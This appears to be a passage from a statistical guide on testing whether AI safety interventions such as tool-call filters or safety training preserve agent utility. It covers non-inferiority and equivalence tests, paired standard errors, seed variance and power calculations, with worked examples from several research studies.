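A team that wants the option of stopping early can use a sequential design, which fixes the number and timing of the tests in advance and makes each one stricter. Suppose the team plans to test after 200 tasks and again after 400. Under Stuart Pocock's design, the filter passes if the p-value is below about 0.030 at either test. Under Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's design, the threshold is about 0.009 at the first test and 0.047 at the second. Both designs keep the total risk of wrongly passing the filter at 5%.

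The team has to choose between Pocock's design and O'Brien and Fleming's beforehand. Pocock's design makes it easier to stop early, but its final test is stricter. If the p-value were 0.10 after 200 tasks and 0.035 after 400, the filter would fail under Pocock's design and pass under O'Brien and Fleming's.

### When the registered rule is wrong

Registration shows that a team followed its rule, but the rule may be poor. Even if Bonás and colleagues had registered their 7-point margin in advance, it would have been larger than the whole effect on Ministral-3-8B.

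*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* tests a system, REFLEX, that gives an agent's routine choices to a specialised decision model and calls a more powerful model only when necessary. The pre-registered 2-point rule described earlier had a reasonable margin but was faulty because it applied only to the observed fall in success. With Kimi K3 as the powerful model, the agent completed all 100 tasks without REFLEX and 98 with it. This 2-point fall was exactly at the limit, so the result passed the rule and failed only the stricter check on the interval, which reached −5 points.

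This rule is far more lenient than a non-inferiority test. Suppose the agent always succeeds without REFLEX and has a true failure rate of 2% with it. The rule would pass REFLEX about 68% of the time, whereas a non-inferiority test at the 5% level should pass it at most 5% of the time. Even with a true loss of 4 points, the rule would pass REFLEX about 23% of the time. The results section states that this was not a formal non-inferiority test, but the introduction describes all three models as "within a 2-point non-inferiority margin".

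One of the two results that passed the stricter check is also doubtful. With DeepSeek as the powerful model, the agent solved the same 86 tasks with and without REFLEX, and the reported interval ran from 0 to 0. That interval came from bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results. If no result changed, none of those samples can contain a change. By the rule of three, losing none of 100 tasks is compatible with a true loss of up to 3 points, which exceeds the margin.

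*PRISM* used a similar rule to protect utility. Bonás and colleagues accepted an intervention only if accuracy on harmless tool tasks fell by no more than 5 points. They checked this on 86 tasks, so an intervention could cause four more failures and still qualify. They point out that meeting this limit does not establish non-inferiority.

### What an independent date adds

A plan in the team's own files proves little to outsiders, because the team could have edited it after seeing the results. Zhang and Yang stored a SHA-256 hash of each frozen file, a short code computed from the file's contents. Any change to the file produces a different code. A hash can show that two files are identical, but not when someone created them. To establish the date, the team has to deposit the plan or its hash with a third party, such as a public registry, a customer or a regulator.

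An independent date shows when the plan existed, but not whether the team already had results. This is a bigger problem for AI than for medicine because drug trials are slow and hard to hide, while a team might run its agent on 400 tasks in an afternoon, look at the results and then register a plan. If a filter's true loss equals the margin and the team privately tests it on ten separate sets of tasks, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%.

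Researchers can also learn from earlier work with the same tasks, even if they don't intend to cheat. Bonás and colleagues disclose that their final test scenarios had appeared in earlier screening, and that they had already looked at some results for those scenarios.

A team can give stronger assurance by having an outside evaluator write new tasks and keep them private until the team has deposited its plan. The evaluator can then run the agent with and without the filter and report every run.

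## Calculating the interval from repeated agent runs

With 400 tasks and a 5-point margin, the approval filter passed, but it would have failed if the standard error had been just over 10% larger. An easy way to get the standard error wrong is to miscount the independent observations, which are results that each provide separate evidence about the true difference.

### The standard error for paired results

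Give each task a score of −1 if the agent lost it (right without the filter, wrong with it), +1 if the agent gained it, and 0 if the result stayed the same. With b tasks lost, c gained and n tasks in total, the average score is the observed difference:

d = (c − b) / n

Every changed task has a squared score of 1, so the average squared score is (b + c)/n. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average:

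variance = (b + c)/n − (b − c)²/n²

The standard error of an average of n independent scores is the square root of the variance divided by n, which simplifies to

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For the approval filter, b is 26, c is 18 and n is 400:

SE = √(44 − 64/400) / 400 ≈ 6.621 / 400 ≈ 1.655 percentage points

The 356 tasks with unchanged results enter the formula only through n, whether the agent got them right or wrong. The wide variation in difficulty between tasks therefore adds nothing to the standard error.

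Suppose the team ignored the pairing and treated the results as two unrelated groups of 400 tasks. Without the filter the agent solved 240 tasks (60%), and with it 232 (58%). The usual formula for two separate groups gives

SE = √(0.60 × 0.40/400 + 0.58 × 0.42/400) ≈ 3.48 percentage points

The 90% interval would then run from −7.7 to +3.7, and the filter would fail the test. Without pairing, the team would need about 1,765 tasks for each version of the agent to bring the standard error back to 1.655 points. The unpaired formula assumes that success on a task without the filter is independent of success on the same task with it. If that were true, about 194 of the 400 tasks would have changed result, but only 44 did.

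Pairing helps less when other conditions vary between the two runs. *When One Step Is Enough* (Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robots work as well when a neural network computes each set of movements in one step instead of several. Both methods were run from the same starting conditions. In 400 pairs of physical trials with a model called π0.5, the advantage of using several steps was 0.5 points, with a 90% interval from −3.0 to +4.0. Without pairing, the interval would have extended about 4.8 points on either side instead of 3.5, so pairing narrowed it much less than in the office example. Sujit and colleagues note that simulated trials match more closely, because a simulator repeats the same physics almost exactly. An agent that works on live websites is probably more like the physical robot than the simulated one.

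### When few results change

The simple formula works well if a reasonable number of tasks change result, but it can fail badly if only a few do. Suppose a filter breaks 3% of tasks and fixes none, and a team tests it for non-inferiority on 100 tasks with a 3-point margin. The true loss equals the margin, so the filter should pass at most 5% of the time. With the simple formula, it passes whenever the agent loses at most one task, which happens about 19% of the time.

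If the agent loses exactly one task, the simple 90% interval runs from −2.6 to +0.6. The lower end is too optimistic because the formula estimates the variation from a single changed task. If no task changes, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width.

Toshiro Tango's 1998 interval avoids this by recalculating the standard error for each possible value of the true difference. If the true loss were 4 points, the standard error in a study of 100 tasks would be about 2.0 points. The observed loss of 1 point would be only about 1.5 standard errors away, so a loss of 4 points stays in the interval. The interval contains every value for which the observed difference is within the number of standard errors allowed by the chosen confidence level. In this example, its lower end is −4.4 points.

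Robert Newcombe's method, which Sujit and colleagues used for success rates, starts with a separate interval for each version's success rate. These are Wilson intervals, which keep some width even when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. For a success rate p, the ends are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Let p₀ and p₁ be the success rates without and with the filter, with Wilson intervals from l₀ to u₀ and from l₁ to u₁. Let φ be the correlation between the paired results, which Newcombe adjusts slightly towards zero when it is positive. The interval for the difference is then

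lower end = d − √[(p₁ − l₁)² − 2φ(p₁ − l₁)(u₀ − p₀) + (u₀ − p₀)²]

upper end = d + √[(u₁ − p₁)² − 2φ(u₁ − p₁)(p₀ − l₀) + (p₀ − l₀)²]

The middle term narrows the interval when the two versions tend to succeed on the same tasks. With one lost task in 100 and a 60% baseline, the lower end is −3.3. With either method, the filter in this example passes only if the agent loses no tasks, which happens just under 5% of the time.

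Either method would also have altered the REFLEX result with DeepSeek, in which none of the 100 task outcomes changed and the reported 95% interval had zero width. Newcombe's interval extends 3.3 points on either side of zero, and Tango's extends 3.7. Both extend beyond the study's 2-point margin, so the result was inconclusive.

However, a better interval does not make an uninformative test useful. One of the robot models failed all 100 attempts to put a spoon in a drawer, both with one step and with several. Newcombe's interval was −2.6 to +2.6 points, which fits inside the study's 3-point margin, but only because the robot could not do the task either way. Sujit and colleagues did not claim equivalence from this result.

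With 44 changed tasks, the choice hardly matters. Newcombe's method moves each end of the approval filter's interval by less than 0.05 points.

### Ten runs of 40 tasks

Suppose the team has only 40 tasks and runs each ten times with the filter and ten times without it. This takes as many runs as testing 400 tasks once with the filter and once without it, but it provides less evidence about office work in general.

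In this version of the study, the filter blocks a tool that two of the tasks need. The agent solved both tasks in all ten runs without the filter, but solves each in only one of ten runs with it. On ten other tasks, it succeeds in one more run than before. The remaining 28 tasks come out the same way every time. In total, the agent loses 18 successful runs and gains 10, so utility again falls by 2.0 points.

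All 18 losses come from two of the 40 tasks. The repeated runs are convincing evidence that the filter breaks those two, but they don't establish how common such tasks are. Two in 40 is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 17%. If the team treated the 400 pairs of runs as 400 tasks, the standard error would be 1.3 points and the filter would pass, even though the runs cover only 40 tasks.

The team can fix this by first averaging the runs within each task. For each task, it then subtracts the success rate without the filter from the success rate with it. This gives 40 differences: two of −0.9, ten of +0.1 and 28 of zero. Their standard deviation is 0.209, so the standard error is 0.209/√40, or 3.3 percentage points. With so few tasks, the team should also use the t distribution, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 1.685.

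| What the team treats as the sample | 90% interval (points) | What the interval applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 40 task averages | −7.6 to +3.6 | Office tasks like these |
| Ten runs within each task | −3.4 to −0.6 | These 40 tasks only |
| 400 separate tasks | −4.2 to +0.2 | Neither |

The narrow interval in the middle row is correct if the 40 tasks are the agent's whole job, such as a fixed list of monthly reports. The interval in the bottom row is too narrow for a claim about office work in general and too wide for a claim about these 40 tasks.

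*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives the variance of an average of correlated repeats, which shows how much the extra runs are worth. For K tasks with m runs each, the effective number of independent tasks is

K × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the differences in repeated runs of the same task. In this example ρ is about 0.59, so the 400 pairs of runs are worth about 64 tasks. Even an unlimited number of repeats would be worth only about 68. A much weaker correlation can also matter. If the 44 changed results in the original study had come from ten runs of 40 tasks, a correlation of 0.03 would have been enough to make the filter fail.

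*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* points out that runs of one task can be independent of each other and still look correlated when a team pools tasks of different difficulty. This correlation arises because the runs share a task and does not mean that one run influences another.

The team can also get an interval by resampling whole tasks. It draws 40 tasks at random from its 40, allowing repeats, keeps every run of each task it draws, and recalculates the difference. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 90% of the results form the interval. About 13% of the samples will contain neither of the two broken tasks, and others will contain four or five copies of them, which reflects the uncertainty about how common such tasks are. This method is useful for scores that have no simple formula for the standard error.

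Tasks can also come in groups. If 400 tasks came from five customers, and all of a given customer's tasks used the same software, a filter that disrupted one customer's software could break a fifth of the tasks. The team should then resample customers, but *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* warns that resampling groups does not solve the problem of having very few of them. With five customers, it would be more honest to limit the claim to those five.

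The robot study shows how much the interval can differ between the two kinds of claim. Its physical trials covered four tasks, with 100 pairs of trials each. For π0.5, using several steps instead of one changed the success rate by −2, +1, −10 and +13 points. Sujit and colleagues acknowledge that pooling tasks breaks the assumption of independent, identically distributed results, but call the effect of this negligible. That seems right for a claim about those four tasks, where the interval was −3.0 to +4.0 points. If the tasks are treated as a sample of kitchen work, the interval runs from about −10.7 to +11.7.

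### Training seeds and test items

When the safety intervention is a round of training, the training adds another source of randomness. A number called a seed determines the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples, so repeating the same training with a different seed produces a somewhat different model.

Knopov and Shvai separate this variation from the variation between test items. Let σ² be the variance in true scores between models trained with different seeds, and v the variance in one model's measured score that comes from the choice of test items. If the team trains n models with each method and tests every model on fresh items, the variance of the difference between the two averages is

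2(σ² + v) / n

assuming both methods vary equally. A larger test set reduces v but not σ². In the comparison by Knopov described earlier, v was only about 14% of the total, so even an unlimited test set would have narrowed the interval by only about 7%. That figure is itself rough, because it comes from two runs per method.

Seed variation depends heavily on the test. Knopov and Shvai analysed 25 copies of the language model BERT that other researchers had trained with the same recipe and different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy between copies was 0.2 points on one language test, 0.5 on another and 6.1 on a third. On the third test, a team that trained one model with a safety method and one without could easily see a loss of 6 points even if the method had no effect on accuracy.

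Most teams test all their models on the same items, so the spread between scores doesn't show how much the scores depend on the choice of items. On the test with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, all 25 copies correctly answered the same 82% of the 872 questions. This kept their scores close together, although a new set of 872 questions would typically have moved each score by about 0.9 points. An interval based only on the spread between copies would omit that uncertainty, so a comparison can pass the equivalence test with that interval but fail once the interval also accounts for the choice of items.

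| What the calculation treats as random | What the interval applies to |
|---|---|
| Test items | These particular trained models, on new items of the same kind |
| Training runs | The training method, on this test set |
| Both | The training method, on new items of the same kind |

A company that has trained one model and will release it can reasonably treat only the items as random. A research team that claims its training method preserves utility needs several training runs, because other people will use the method with other seeds. Those runs should repeat every random stage that users of the method would repeat. None of the three intervals applies to other kinds of tasks, which would need other benchmarks.

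Using the same seeds for both methods may not help the way using the same tasks does. In two comparisons of small image classifiers, Knopov and Shvai found that the results of models trained with the same seed were negatively correlated (−0.23 and −0.44). With only ten pairs in each comparison, these correlations could be due to chance, but there was no sign that matching seeds made the comparisons more precise.

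### How often the intervals contain the true difference

Knopov and Shvai simulated what happens when researchers ignore seed variation. They generated studies comparing two training methods with a known true difference, usually zero, and tested all the models on the same 4,000 items. For each combination of settings, they ran 1,000 studies and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true difference.

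They compared a bootstrap that resampled only the test items, keeping the trained models fixed, with a two-level bootstrap that resampled both the training runs and the items.

When the standard deviation between seeds was 1 point, the items-only interval contained the true difference only about 53% of the time. Coverage was about the same with 12 runs per method as with two, because averaging more runs made the estimate more accurate but also made the interval narrower. The method would have been valid for comparing the particular models in each study.

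The two-level bootstrap did much better, though not with very few runs. With the same seed variation, its intervals contained the true difference 83.5% of the time with two runs per method and 94% to 95% of the time with five to eight. When seed variation was small, the intervals were too wide and contained the true difference 98% to 100% of the time. Intervals that wide would make a team miss some real equivalence, but they would not make a harmful intervention look safe.

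To see why two runs give a poor result, suppose the test set is so large that item noise is negligible. Resampling two runs can only produce scores between the two the team observed, so the 95% interval stretches from the smallest to the largest difference between a run of one method and a run of the other. It contains zero only if the two methods' ranges of scores overlap. If the methods are identical, the four runs, ranked by score, can be split between them in six equally likely ways. In two of these, both runs of one method beat both runs of the other, so the interval misses zero a third of the time.

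Five runs are not always enough either. When the models agreed more closely on individual items, there was less item noise to widen the interval, and coverage fell to 72.5% with two runs and only about 90% with five. The simulations used one family of score distributions and one test set size, so the exact figures will not carry over to every study.

For three or fewer runs per method, Knopov and Shvai recommend the Welch interval, which uses one score per run and the t distribution. Its standard error is

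SE = √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the scores for methods A and B, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of runs. With two runs each, the t distribution makes the interval very wide. In Knopov's comparison, the 90% Welch interval ran from −3.2 to +4.3 points of AUROC, while the 95% two-level bootstrap interval ran only from −0.5 to +1.6. Both crossed the 1-point margin. With a margin of 2 points, the bootstrap would have declared the methods equivalent on the strength of four training runs.

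All of these methods can give a misleading interval when failures are rare. If 5% of safety-training runs produced a badly damaged model, five runs would include no such model about 77% of the time. The interval would then be narrow and centred on the wrong value. Knopov and Shvai advise checking individual runs for failures like this before testing the average, although a few runs without failures cannot rule them out.

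### Keeping the result of every task

The team can't do any of the paired calculations if it saves only total scores. Suppose the team with the approval filter recorded only that the agent had 240 successes without the filter and 232 with it. The agent might have lost 8 tasks and gained none, or lost 168 and gained 160. The observed difference is −2.0 points in both cases, but the 90% interval would run from −3.2 to −0.8 in the first and from −9.4 to +5.4 in the second.

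*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) had this problem in an otherwise large experiment. It tested whether encouraging language models to reason longer would help them solve puzzles that require tracking a changing sequence. Each model attempted the same 5,000 puzzles three times under each condition. On the harder puzzles, the encouragement raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.2 points across 12 models. Equivalence tests with a 5-point margin succeeded for the four models in the paper's table.

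Those tests used only three average scores per condition. Guo and colleagues had saved the result of every puzzle but had not matched each puzzle's results across the two conditions. They could not count how many puzzles the models gained or lost, so they could not run a paired test. They call their evidence of equivalence "suggestive" for this reason, and note that a paired test would have needed no further model calls.

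The three runs were also poor substitutes for independent samples. The researchers had turned off the models' random sampling, so changing the seed did nothing. The remaining variation came from the servers and hardware. Scores varied between runs about as much as if each run had contained 600 independent puzzles instead of 5,000. Guo and colleagues attribute this to technical conditions that affect many puzzles in a run at once. Resampling the runs would not have helped, because three runs allow only ten different resamples.

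The conclusion may well be right. For GPT-4o, the encouragement raised accuracy by 0.8 points. An unpaired interval calculated from the reported standard deviations is about −2.2 to +3.8 points, which is inside the margin. But that interval applies to repeated runs on the same puzzles, and it depends on three runs capturing the usual variation between sessions. Linked records would have allowed a separate check across thousands of puzzles.

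A team can avoid this problem with very little effort by saving one row for every run, with the task's identifier, the system version, the run number, the time and the result. If tasks are grouped by customer or project, the row should also name the group. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* recommends a similar table of tasks and repeated runs for each fixed version of a system. The team should also alternate runs with and without the filter. If it ran all the unfiltered tasks on Monday and all the filtered ones on Tuesday, a change in the servers overnight could look like an effect of the filter, and the team could not separate the two afterwards.

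## Why a wide interval means too little data, and how much is enough

The approval filter passed its test on 400 tasks with a 5-point margin. Suppose the team had run only 100 tasks, and the agent had lost 6 and gained 4. The observed loss would still be 2 points, but the standard error would be nearly twice as large:

SE = √(6 + 4 − 2²/100) / 100 ≈ 3.16 percentage points

The 90% interval would run from −7.2 to +3.2 points, and the filter would fail the test. The observed loss would be the same as before, but the team could no longer rule out a loss of 6 or 7 points.

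### Where the interval can lie

The conclusion depends on where the interval lies relative to both the margin and zero. The next table shows five utility results, all with a margin of 5 points.

| Study | 90% interval (points) | What the team can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Approval filter, 400 tasks | −4.7 to +0.7 | Equivalent: any change is smaller than 5 points |
| Approval filter, 4,000 tasks | −2.9 to −1.1 | Equivalent, although utility does fall |
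| Strict filter, 400 tasks | −10.2 to −5.8 | Utility falls by more than 5 points |
| Approval filter, 100 tasks | −7.2 to +3.2 | Inconclusive |
| Another filter, 400 tasks (34 lost, 18 gained) | −6.9 to −1.1 | Utility falls, but the team cannot tell whether by 5 points or more |

A result is inconclusive when the interval contains both negligible differences and differences beyond the margin. The result for the filter in the last row is statistically significant (p = 0.026) but still inconclusive. The team knows that this filter reduces utility, but the loss could be an acceptable 1.5 points or an unacceptable 6.5.

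The verdict also depends on the claim. An interval from −1 to +7 would establish non-inferiority but leave equivalence inconclusive.

An inconclusive study can still rule out some effects. With 100 tasks, the team has evidence against a loss of more than 7.2 points and against a gain of more than 3.2. Axelsson points out that a result usually labelled inconclusive can also show that the standard treatment is non-inferior to the new one. Here, the results show that the agent without the filter is non-inferior to the agent with it, because they rule out a 5-point gain from the filter. That could matter to someone who hoped the filter would improve the agent's work.

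### Why a failed test is not evidence of harm

On the 100 tasks, the difference test gives p = 0.53 and the equivalence test gives p = 0.17. The team therefore cannot claim either that the filter reduces utility or that any reduction is below 5 points. Treating the failed equivalence test as a sign of harm would be the same mistake as treating a non-significant difference as a sign of safety.

The failed test gives the team almost no evidence about whether the filter lowers task utility, because a study of only 100 tasks would nearly always fail either way. If the filter made no difference and 11% of tasks changed result by chance, as in the larger study, the equivalence test would fail about 95% of the time. If the filter lowered task utility by 5 points, the test would fail about 97% of the time.

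A study is underpowered if it is unlikely to establish its claim even when the claim is true. Low power is a flaw in the design that the team can find before running the study, whereas "inconclusive" describes a result. An underpowered study will usually be inconclusive, but a large study can be too if the true loss is close to the margin.

Axelsson warns that "spin" is a particular danger when researchers report inconclusive findings from equivalence and non-inferiority trials. A safety team might write that utility was "largely preserved" or that the results "trend towards equivalence". Both phrases suggest a conclusion that the 100 tasks do not support.

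### Fifteen customer-service tasks

*Stateful CARS* requires non-inferiority on utility in its protocol and includes a trial of a filter similar to the approval filter. The agent handled requests from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. A program around the agent logged tool calls that had failed for predictable reasons, such as a missing record, and blocked matching calls in later tasks. The researchers ran the first 15 of the benchmark's 115 retail tasks with two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.

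With Sonnet, the agent succeeded on 7 of the 15 tasks without the filter and 8 with it, gaining three and losing two. The filter blocked calls on only three tasks, so at least two of those five changes probably came from ordinary variation between runs. With Haiku, successes fell from 3 to 1. Only two tasks changed result, and McNemar's test cannot give a p-value below 0.5 with two changes, so it could not have found a significant difference.

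The filter's benefit was just as uncertain. Haiku made 36 invalid tool calls without the filter and 25 with it, but a single task accounted for 10 of the 11-call reduction.

The researchers then tested six variants of the experiment for non-inferiority, using a pre-declared margin of 10 points. Four failed only because their intervals were too wide. *Stateful CARS* describes this as a lack of power and "not evidence of harm". Two variants used the same Haiku configuration, yet one showed a loss of 13.3 points and the other a gain of 13.3. With only 15 tasks, each of those changes amounts to two tasks.

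Pooling all six variants gave a difference of zero, with an interval from −8.9 to +10.0 points, calculated by resampling whole tasks. Treating the 90 pairs of runs as independent would have given a slightly narrower interval, from −8.9 to +8.9.

The lower end of the pooled interval is above −10, so the filter would formally pass a non-inferiority test. *Stateful CARS* still concludes that 15 tasks cannot establish non-inferiority and leaves the utility question unresolved. It does not discuss the pooled lower limit separately, but its reasons for caution apply there too. The pooled figure averages several versions of the experiment, and a user can learn little from an average of zero when repeating one configuration moved the result from −13.3 to +13.3. Relying on the pooled interval while ignoring the four variants that failed would also have been selective.

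The pass is also statistically fragile. Bootstrapping only 15 tasks tends to produce intervals that are too narrow. An interval based on the t distribution would be roughly a tenth wider, with its lower end at about −10.5 points or below, outside the margin. The tasks were also not fully independent, because the filter learned from earlier ones, and the researchers tried only one task order.

They estimate that a proper test would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks, or 150 to 1,500. Even 150 is more than the 115 tasks in the whole retail set, so someone would have to write new ones.

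### An estimate on the edge of the margin

More data will not make every failed test pass. *The Organization of Inference* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) compared two ways of running a coding agent with a budget of 12,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. One version started the task immediately, and the other spent part of its budget on a plan. As with a safety intervention, the statistical question is whether the added step makes the agent succeed less often.

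Each version attempted each of 40 programming tasks six times, three times with each of two models. The direct version solved 55.4%, and the planning version solved 10.0 percentage points fewer, with a 95% interval for the difference from −20.4 to 0.0. One planning run had no valid result and counts as a failure; counting it as a success makes the loss 9.6 points. An ordinary difference test gave p = 0.099.

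The equivalence margin was 10 points, the same as the estimated loss, so the test gave p = 0.50. If the true loss from planning were 10 points, about half of such studies would show a smaller loss than this one and half a larger loss.

More tasks would narrow the interval around the true difference, but the best estimate of that difference is a 10-point loss, which equals the margin. If the true loss is exactly 10 points, the planning version will pass in only about 5% of studies, however large they are. Another 5% will indicate a loss of more than 10 points, and the other 90% will be inconclusive.

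The estimate is uncertain, so a larger study could still establish equivalence if the true loss is smaller. Judging by the width of the interval, an 80% chance of doing so would require about 270 tasks if the true loss were 5 points and about 6,700 if it were 9 points. Zhang and colleagues sensibly conclude that a substantial loss from planning remains possible and that the data do not support a meaningful advantage.

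Forty tasks are enough when the difference is large. With a budget of 24,000 tokens, the planning version succeeded on 82.5% of its attempts and the direct version on 52.9%. The 95% interval for the 29.6-point difference was 20.8 to 38.8 points, entirely beyond the margin.

### Calculating power before the study

A team can estimate its chance of passing before it runs any tasks. Let Δ be the true difference, and assume that the observed difference d varies around it in a normal distribution with a known standard error. The team will declare equivalence when the whole interval fits inside the margin, which happens when

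−δ + z × SE < d < δ − z × SE

The probability that d falls between these limits is the probability that it is below the upper one, plus the probability that it is above the lower one, minus 1. Writing Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, this gives

power for equivalence = Φ((δ − Δ)/SE − z) + Φ((δ + Δ)/SE − z) − 1

If the result is negative, the power is approximately zero, because the interval is too wide to fit inside the margin wherever its centre lies. Knopov and Shvai derive this formula for comparisons between training methods. A non-inferiority test has only the lower limit, so

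power for non-inferiority = Φ((δ + Δ)/SE − z)

To use either formula, the team needs to predict the standard error. In a paired study of n tasks, where q is the share of tasks that change result, it is

SE = √((q − Δ²)/n)

Suppose the team wants 80% power and expects no true difference. Substituting this standard error into the non-inferiority formula and solving for n gives

n = q × (1.645 + 0.842)² / δ²

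The 1.645 comes from the 5% error level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. For equivalence, 1.282 replaces 0.842 because the study can fail at either margin. With no true difference, the two failures are equally likely, so each can have a probability of at most 10% to keep 80% power.

With 11% of tasks changing result and a 5-point margin, the team needs

non-inferiority: n = 0.11 × 2.487² / 0.05² ≈ 272 tasks

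equivalence: n = 0.11 × 2.927² / 0.05² ≈ 377 tasks

With a 2-point margin, the required numbers of tasks rise to about 1,700 and 2,355. The formula divides by the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks. The number is also proportional to q, so an agent whose results change twice as often needs twice as many tasks.

These figures assume that the filter does not reduce task utility, which is optimistic. If the team expects a true loss, the required sample size depends on the gap between that loss and the margin. The next table keeps the 5-point margin and 80% power.

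| True loss (points) | Tasks for non-inferiority | Tasks for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 | 377 |
| 1 | 425 | 444 |
| 2 | 753 | 753 |
| 3 | 1,686 | 1,686 |
| 4 | 6,702 | 6,702 |

The two columns agree from 2 points onwards, because a filter that lowers utility has almost no chance of appearing to raise it by 5 points. The original study of 400 tasks had about a 91% chance of showing non-inferiority if the filter did not change utility, but only about a 57% chance if the filter lowered it by 2 points. A study of 753 tasks is well powered if the filter lowers utility by 2 points, but if the filter lowers it by 4, the study will be inconclusive about 78% of the time.

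The team should plan for the largest loss at which it would still want the filter to pass. If it would accept a 2-point loss, it needs about 750 tasks. With only 272, it would fail to establish non-inferiority for more than half of the filters with that loss.

Eighty per cent power is only a convention, and it means one in five studies of a harmless filter will fail to show that it is harmless. The team needs about 377 tasks for non-inferiority and 476 for equivalence to reach 90% power when there is no true difference.

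The formula also gives a rough check on the sample-size estimate in *Stateful CARS*. With Sonnet, a third of the tasks changed result. At that rate, a 10-point margin requires about 206 tasks for non-inferiority and 285 for equivalence. That is 14 to 19 times the 15 tasks the researchers ran, near the lower end of their estimate.

Sometimes the number of tasks is fixed, for example because the team has only 100 realistic ones. It can then rearrange the formula to find the smallest margin for which it would have 80% power:

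δ = 2.487 × √(q/n) = 2.487 × √(0.11/100) ≈ 8.2 points

If users would not accept a loss of 8 points, the team knows before starting that 100 tasks will probably not answer their question.

All of these numbers are counts of independent tasks, not repeated runs of the same tasks, and they are unreliable if only a handful of results change.

### Two training runs when twelve were needed

When the intervention is a round of training, a team that wants to make a claim about the training method has to plan the number of training runs, and each run may cost far more than a task. If the scores of separate runs have standard deviation τ, the rule of Knopov and Shvai for 80% power with no true difference is

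n = 2τ² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

for each method. The factor of 2 appears because both methods contribute noise.

They applied the rule to Knopov's earlier study, which failed to show equivalence (p = 0.33) with two runs per method and a margin of 1 point of AUROC. The estimated standard deviation of 0.80 points gives about 11 runs per method, or 12 after allowing for the extra uncertainty in small samples. With two runs, the 90% interval would typically extend about 2.3 points on either side of the estimate, too wide to fit within a 1-point margin even if the two methods had tied exactly. Simulated studies with the same noise established equivalence only about 3% of the time, mostly when the runs agreed unusually well.

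Twelve runs per method would be enough only if the methods were truly equal. If the true difference were the 0.56 points that Knopov observed, 12 runs per method would give 36% power, and reaching 80% would take about 42. The margin has an even larger effect on the number of runs required, which falls from 45 per method at a margin of 0.5 points to about five at 2 points.

The figure of 12 is very uncertain because it is based on a standard deviation estimated from four runs. Even if the scores are normally distributed and equally variable for both methods, the 95% range for the required number is 4 to about 430. Knopov and Shvai therefore treat 12 as an order-of-magnitude estimate. In their simulations, the rule was accurate for studies with at least five runs per method and power of 20% or more, and they advise raising any answer below five to five.

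An analysis of public data shows that a small study can often fail to establish an equivalence that a larger one supports. The analysis compared two pairs of training settings for a small image classifier, such as two different optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model during training). With ten matched runs of each setting, both comparisons passed an equivalence test with a 1-point margin on accuracy. Of all possible subsets of two matched runs, only 2% to 4% passed. Of the subsets of five, 7% to 9% passed.

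Some benchmarks are too noisy for a tight margin to be practical. For the language test on which copies of BERT varied by 6.1 points, the rule requires 636 runs per method for a margin of 1 point and 27 for a margin of 5. A team in that position would do better to look for a more stable test, since few users would need to know that accuracy on this one had changed by less than a point.

### What a pilot can tell the team

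Knopov and Shvai recommend a small pilot study of four to six training runs per method to estimate the noise, then a main study of the size the rule requires. The simplest approach is to leave the pilot runs out of the final test. Otherwise the same results would help determine both the size of the study and its outcome, and the usual 5% error limit might not hold.

They tested this procedure on 1,000 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. They drew two groups of copies at random and treated the groups as two methods, so the true difference was zero. In each trial, they drew a pilot of five runs per method, applied the rule with a target of 80% power, and then drew fresh runs for the main study.

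The procedure fell well short of its target. The main study established equivalence in 66% of trials with a margin of 1.73 points and in 60% with a margin of 1 point. About two-thirds of the pilots had produced run counts that were too low. One reason is that a standard deviation estimated from a few runs is more often too low than too high. The classifier also trained badly on a minority of seeds, and ten pilot runs include none of the worst 5% of seeds about 60% of the time.

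A more cautious version of the procedure worked much better. It used an upper 80% confidence limit for the variance instead of the pilot's estimate, in case the pilot had underestimated the variance by chance. Success rates rose to 80% and 78%. The average number of runs for both methods together, including the pilot, rose from 34 to 50 with the wider margin and from 77 to 121 with the narrower one.

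The same precaution adds only about 100 tasks for the approval filter. Suppose the team runs a pilot of 50 tasks and 5 of them change result. Planning with that 10% share requires 247 tasks for a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin and no expected loss. Planning with the upper 80% limit for the share, about 14%, requires 350. If the true share is 11%, the smaller study has about 77% power and the larger one about 88%.

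The team should not use the pilot to guess the filter's true loss. With 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 4.7 points, so a filter that lowers utility by 2 points could easily appear to lower it by 7 or raise it by 3. The team can choose the loss to plan for without a pilot, by deciding which filters it wants to pass.

### Power calculated from the observed result

After an inconclusive study, researchers sometimes calculate the power it would have had if the true difference were exactly the one they observed. The statisticians John Hoenig and Dennis Heisey argued in 2001 that this "observed power" adds nothing to the analysis. The algebra is short. Replacing Δ with d in the formula for non-inferiority gives

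observed power = Φ((δ + d)/SE − z) = Φ(T₋ − z)

where T₋ is the statistic that the team already used to calculate its p-value. Each p-value therefore corresponds to exactly one value of observed power. A p-value of 0.05 always gives 50%. In the 100-task study, p = 0.17 gives 24%, and in the 400-task study, p = 0.035 gives 57%. Every study that fails the test has observed power below 50%, so announcing afterwards that the study was "underpowered" on this basis only repeats that it failed.

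Observed power is more misleading when researchers use it to defend a claim of no difference, arguing that a nonsignificant result from a high-power study means there is probably no difference. Suppose two teams each run 400 tasks with the same standard error as before and observe losses of 1 point and 3 points, neither of them significant. Observed power for the difference test is about 9% for the first team and 44% for the second. By this argument, the second study would be better evidence that its filter does not reduce task utility, even though the observed loss was three times as large.

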